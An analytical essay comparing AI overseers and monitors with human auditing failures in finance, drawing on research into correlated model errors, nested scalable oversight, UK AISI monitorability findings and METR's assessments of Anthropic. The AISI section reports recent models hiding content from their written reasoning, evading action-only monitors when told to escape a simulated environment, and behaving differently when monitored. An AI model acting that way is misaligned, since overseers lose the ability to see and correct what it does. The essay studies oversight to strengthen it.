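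How much the lack of penalties matters for an AI overseer depends on what would tempt it to approve bad work. For an Andersen partner, the gain from approving bad work, g in the deterrence condition, included fees and a career. If an AI overseer gains nothing by approving it, g is zero and there is nothing to deter. The missing penalties then matter only if something else would lead the overseer to approve bad work.

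An AI overseer may have learned to approve too much if developers trained it on the judgments of people who disliked being interrupted by alarms. It might also share goals with the system it is checking. A fine would change neither of these. Developers can retrain an overseer that makes mistakes, which is more direct than fining a firm and hoping that its partners take notice. But they can correct only the mistakes that someone finds, so retraining depends on the chance of exposure, just as penalties do. If nobody notices a bad approval, training may even reinforce it.

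The company that runs the AI overseer chooses which overseer to use, and it can still be fined, sued and embarrassed. A developer in a hurry could pick a lenient monitor, as banks picked lenient rating agencies. The second step is therefore true of the AI system but not of the people who decide how strict it is, and penalties for those people may matter more than any penalty for the AI system.

Penalties deal mainly with compromised overseers and to some extent with careless ones. AI overseers lack this partial remedy, which is a disadvantage, but that doesn't by itself show that AI oversight is less reliable than human oversight. Their relative reliability depends on how often each fails and how badly.

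### Is it enough to beat the human record?

One reply to the objection is that AI oversight only has to be better than what people have managed. That baseline is low. At large American companies around 2000, only about a third of frauds were detected.

The reply is correct that perfection is the wrong standard. Nobody proposes abolishing auditing because auditors miss frauds, and it would be odd to demand more of an AI system doing the same job with the same stakes. But "better" can mean several things, and finance is a poor guide to some of them.

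| What to compare | Human oversight in finance | AI overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | About a third of frauds | Scores on test tasks, but little is known about rates in real use |
| Dependence between layers | Unmeasured, though the layers often shared the same evidence | Researchers have measured it on exam questions, where it is high |
| Time to exposure | Five years from the first press questions at Wirecard, 16 from the first complaint about Madoff | Possibly seconds for an action the monitor flags, unknown for one it misses |
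| Size of loss | On average about 16 percent of a company's value | Depends on what the checked system is able to do |
| Whether the loss can be undone | Partly: Enron's investors recovered about $7.2 billion | Sometimes, but nobody can recall stolen data |

The one-third figure can't be compared directly with a monitor's score on a test, because the two measure different things. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the bad actions researchers give it is not necessarily almost three times as good as the people who oversee companies.

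The one-third estimate covers everyone who might expose a fraud, including journalists and employees, over a period of years. A monitor's score covers one overseer, usually on one kind of task and over a short period. The people who hid the frauds also knew how auditors work and chose their methods accordingly, whereas the difficulty of a monitor's test depends on who wrote it.

Researchers also know how many faults they put into a test, but nobody knows how many there are in real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, faced this problem when it used a monitor to look for cheating by models in its own evaluations. It compared the monitor's results with cases that people had identified by hand to estimate how many the monitor missed. AISI still treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have overlooked some attempts. The people who identified cases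 by hand may also have missed some.

False alarms are another reason a test score can mislead. Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 90 percent of the harmful actions and 1 percent of the harmless ones. It raises about 10,090 alarms, of which 90 are real. If the staff can investigate only 1,000 alarms, chosen at random, they will find about 9 of the 100 harmful actions. The whole arrangement therefore detects about 9 percent of harmful actions, even though the monitor flags 90 percent of them. The staff could do better by ranking the alarms or letting the monitor block actions by itself, though blocking would also stop about 10,000 harmless actions.

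Even a fair comparison of detection rates would leave out the size of the losses. Suppose two systems have 100 faults each. Human overseers miss 67 faults in the first, and each missed fault causes a loss of 1 unit, for a total of 67. AI overseers miss only 10 in the second, but each causes a loss of 50 units, for a total of 500. The AI overseers catch far more faults, yet the total loss is more than seven times as large. Their total would be smaller only if a missed fault in the second system caused less than 6.7 times the loss of one in the first.

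These numbers are invented, and the comparison could go the other way. Missing a chatbot's wrong refund, for instance, may lead to smaller losses than missing an accounting fraud. The example matters most for AI systems that have access to dangerous tools or help train their successors. A fault in a widely used model is present everywhere the model runs, whereas an accounting fraud seldom spreads to other companies.

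Scandals lead to reforms only after the harm is done, which is a problem when the losses cannot be undone. Congress could create the PCAOB after Enron because the harm, though large, left Congress and the stock market in working order. If a single failure could be catastrophic, a record of learning from failures offers little reassurance, whether the overseers are people or machines. For such risks, AI oversight should have to meet a higher standard than doing better than human oversight did in finance.

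A better test would give human reviewers and an AI monitor the same logs, with the same planted faults and the same budget. It would count the faults each caught, the false alarms each raised, and the faults both missed. The last count is the most useful for deciding whether to combine human and AI review. The human reviewers might well do worse than auditors, because no one can carefully read a million actions.

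### Do AI overseers make the same mistakes?

The value of a second AI overseer depends on whether it errs on the same cases as the first. Researchers can measure this overlap because many models have answered the same thousands of questions with known answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public sets of test results and a résumé-screening task. On one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time.

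Models shared more errors when they came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. A company that buys a competitor's model to oversee its own may therefore get less independence than it expects.

A made-up example shows how correlated errors weaken oversight. Suppose a model answers 10 percent of questions wrongly, and a second, equally accurate model judges each answer by comparing it with its own. If their errors are independent, the judge will be wrong on 10 percent of the questions the first model gets wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer on a third of those, it approves about 3 percent of the first model's errors. If the judge is instead wrong on 60 percent of the questions the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, it approves 36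 percent of the errors, even though its overall accuracy is the same.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will agree often simply because both are right. It takes the form

**similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)**

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time on four-option questions should agree about 81 percent of the time. If they actually agree 95 percent of the time, their similarity is about 0.73, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means complete agreement. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer.)

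Goel and colleagues then had models judge one another's answers. In one set of comparisons, a Google model judged dozens of other models, each on its answers to about 8,700 questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. An auditor who trained at the same firm as the client's finance chief might show the same bias, even without considering fees.

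Goel and colleagues also found that a stronger model trained on a weaker one's labels improved more when the two had learned different things. This suggests that developers should choose overseers partly for how much they differ from the system they check, even if those overseers are somewhat less accurate. That may become difficult, because both Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar errors.

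Both papers have limits as evidence about oversight. Much of their analysis used multiple-choice questions, and Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models may have good reasons to prefer those answers. Human experts might also converge on the most tempting wrong answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier and were much weaker than those of late 2026. But in both papers, models tended to share more errors as they improved, so better models alone are no reason to expect less of the common-cause failure that weakened the layers of oversight in finance.

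### Can a weaker system oversee a stronger one?

Andersen's staff probably understood Enron's accounting about as well as Enron did, but an AI overseer may have to check a system more capable than itself. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) tries to estimate how often such oversight succeeds.

They treated oversight as a contest and gave each player an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. If the overseer's score is lower than its opponent's, its chance of winning is

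**1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))**

With a gap of 400 points, this is about 9 percent. A model's score in a particular oversight game may differ from its general ability, because some games favor the overseer. Engels and colleagues first tried the framework on a version of the simple game Nim, then applied it to four other games: Mafia, in which players try to identify hidden opponents; Debate; Backdoor Code, in which the overseer looks for a deliberate flaw in a program; and Wargames.

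They also examined nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, people trust the stronger model and use it to oversee the next. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer, but they also add contests, and the overseer has to win every one. The table applies the Elo formula to a total gap of 400 points, first with no advantage for the overseer and then with an invented advantage of 400 points at each step.

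| Steps | Success with no advantage | Success with a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step of 400 points | 9% | 50% |
| 2 steps of 200 points | 6% | 58% |
| 4 steps of 100 points | 2% | 52% |
| 8 steps of 50 points | 0.1% | 37% |

In this example, two steps are best if the overseer has an advantage, and one step is best if it has none. Engels and colleagues likewise found that there is an optimal number of levels. In finance, by contrast, any one overseer could have stopped the fraud, so an extra one adds protection unless it makes the others careless. Nested oversight fails if any single level fails.

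When the AI being overseen was 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer in general ability, nested oversight succeeded an estimated 51.7 percent of the time in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. The rates for Backdoor Code and Wargames are barely above the 9 percent that the standard Elo formula gives an overseer with no advantage. All the rates fell further for stronger systems.

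These rates come from games in which the stronger system is trying to win, so they don't predict how often overseers will miss an ordinary AI system's mistakes. The differences between the games may be more informative than the rates. A developer might be able to turn a task that is hard to oversee into one that resembles Debate, just as an auditor can replace a difficult judgment about a client's honesty with a letter to its bank.

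Having a person make the final decision may not solve the problem. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias*, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after searching online, including when the answers were wrong.

### What AISI found in 2026

Developers already use recursive AI oversight. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text where it plans them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

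*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 AISI report based on 25 expert interviews, warned that oversight could become harder. AISI's tests of new models since then have borne this out. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

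In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The best earlier model managed only 6-minute problems, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A monitor that relies on written reasoning therefore has less to read on problems of a given difficulty.

AISI also asked models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. When told to escape a simulated closed environment, recent models also evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did. Because AISI told the models what to do, these results show what they can do, not how often they would do it unprompted. AISI still considers monitoring useful but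 sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Where AI overseers may do better or worse

The most promising advantage of AI overseers is that developers can test them repeatedly. A developer can give a monitor the same case a thousand times, with and without one detail, and compare how often the monitor approves it. No one could have rerun the Enron audit without the consulting fees to see how often Andersen would still have approved the Raptors. A developer can also plant faults without telling the monitor and measure in an afternoon what share of them it catches, whereas the estimate that a third of frauds come to light depended on the sudden collapse of an audit firm.

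AI overseers can also read every action. Auditors and PCAOB inspectors work from samples, which is why KPMG gained so much by stealing the lists of audits to be inspected. If the overseer reads everything, there is no such list to steal. An AI overseer has no fees to lose and no prospect of a job with the company it checks, so the bargains Tirole described between supervisors and the people they supervise would need a different incentive.

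Another advantage of AI oversight is that developers can log everything the overseer reads and writes. By contrast, Andersen's team destroyed documents, and Wirecard said that no formal minutes existed for important meetings. But a log reveals less if the overseer does more of its reasoning without writing it down, and the company that keeps the log can refuse to show it to anyone.

Each of these advantages has a weakness. AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, so a repeated test may only measure behavior during tests. Audit teams also behave differently when they can predict an inspection, but the main reason to prefer an AI monitor is that it can be tested repeatedly, and a monitor that recognizes tests would make those tests unreliable. Reading everything helps little if all the copies of a monitor overlook the same thing. Copies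 of a model have identical weaknesses, unlike two audit partners at one firm, who have different backgrounds and clients, so one flaw can affect every company that uses the model.

An AI overseer also cannot go to a newspaper, as an employee can, unless someone gives it a way to. Developers might be reluctant to build an overseer that could expose them, and they would have some good reasons, since thousands of copies could send the press a false accusation and do a lot of damage.

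### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For now, people have to judge whether the AI overseers inside a company are good enough, and outsiders have to rely on whoever is given access to inspect it. Outside assessment of AI companies is itself meta-oversight, and it is still new.

In November 2026 METR published its findings on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

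Readers cannot check the most important parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This concern is reasonable, especially for anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast, but the redactions leave the public with METR's judgment and little of the evidence for it.

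METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The law bars the PCAOB from saying as much about what it leaves out of its inspection reports. Redaction is also avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

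Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why inside access matters. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company had exceeded two overall, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Someone with only the public version could not have known that the figure was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

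### Who pays, who gets in and who checks the assessor

METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its assessments, but companies give it access to their models and free tokens (units of model use that they normally sell), according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). This is a clear improvement on the issuer-pays model because METR loses no fee if it reaches an unwelcome conclusion.

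Gyges does not think this makes METR independent. The tokens are worth a lot of money, some of METR's staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research center with some of them. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. These facts would worry an audit regulator, but they do not show that anyone influenced METR's conclusions. METR disclosed the social ties itself.

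Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked the evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about dangers from AI. These ties might make an evaluator too alarmed, just as friendship with AI researchers might make one too lenient. Few people are qualified to do the work, so it may be difficult to find evaluators with neither tie.

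Evaluators' dependence on access seems a bigger problem than their dependence on money. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Auditors who exposed a fraud often lost the client, but an evaluator that criticizes a company could lose its only way of seeing the evidence. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Whatever the reason, a company that can remove a question from its own examination has power over its evaluator, as Enron had over its auditors.

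Access has varied a great deal. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the text of the summary before METR signed off on it. The accounting panel at Wirecard also got most of its evidence from the company it was examining, but unlike METR, it could not test anything for itself.

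In October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. The terms of the November assessment allowed any non-public information to be redacted, so the newer terms should let METR publish more, depending on how widely Anthropic reads the categories.

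METR has shown that it will criticize a company that gives it access. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and wrote that it would likely have disagreed on that evidence alone (METR, 2026). Few audit opinions are that blunt. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". But we can learn little from one published criticism about how many problems METR missed, just as we can learn little about an auditor's other audits from its refusal to sign one set of accounts.

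METR, the assessor, has no regular overseer, and no public body inspects its files as the PCAOB inspects those of audit firms. METR reported that one member of its team assessing Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. This is good practice, and better than how the PCAOB handled Jeffrey Wada, but the review was still internal to METR.

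### Proposals for independent audits

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give embedded outside evaluators ongoing access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators require expertise and independence, which rules out anyone who holds shares in the company they assess or depends on it financially.

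The comparison with banks is misleading in one important respect, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and suggests that the company could at least have signed an agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers. Gyges also objects that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to watch a company with thousands. That objection is easier to answer, because an assessor that looks at a few well-chosen questions does not need a large staff. A handful of journalists did more to expose Wirecard than the German authorities did.

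Congress could compel disclosure without any new audit system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the assessment and accepts the redactions as necessary to get it. But he thinks Congress should want to see the full version, and he endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Legislators could read the evidence in private, which would address Anthropic's concern about competitors, though they would need technical staff to interpret it.

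Ajeya Cotra of METR worries that it is too early to talk about auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that there are no settled ways to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could verify. An auditor can check Enron's accounts against a rule on who must control a special purpose entity, but nobody has written an equivalent rule for AI.

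If Cotra is right, an outside opinion that an AI system is safe will for now resemble a credit rating more than an audit, because it is a forecast that a year without a disaster does little to confirm. The rating agencies' experience suggests that such opinions are most dangerous when others rely on them without looking further, for example if a law let any company with a favorable assessment release its models.

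A company could make an assessment easier to trust by letting a second evaluator examine the same unredacted evidence and reach its own estimate before seeing the first. The evaluators could then publish both estimates and the difference between them without revealing anything that would help a competitor. Anthropic already works with other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, but evaluators who examine different subjects don't check one another's work. The second evaluator would also need to get some of its evidence directly from the company's systems, because two teams relying on the same summary from managers would share any mistake in it.
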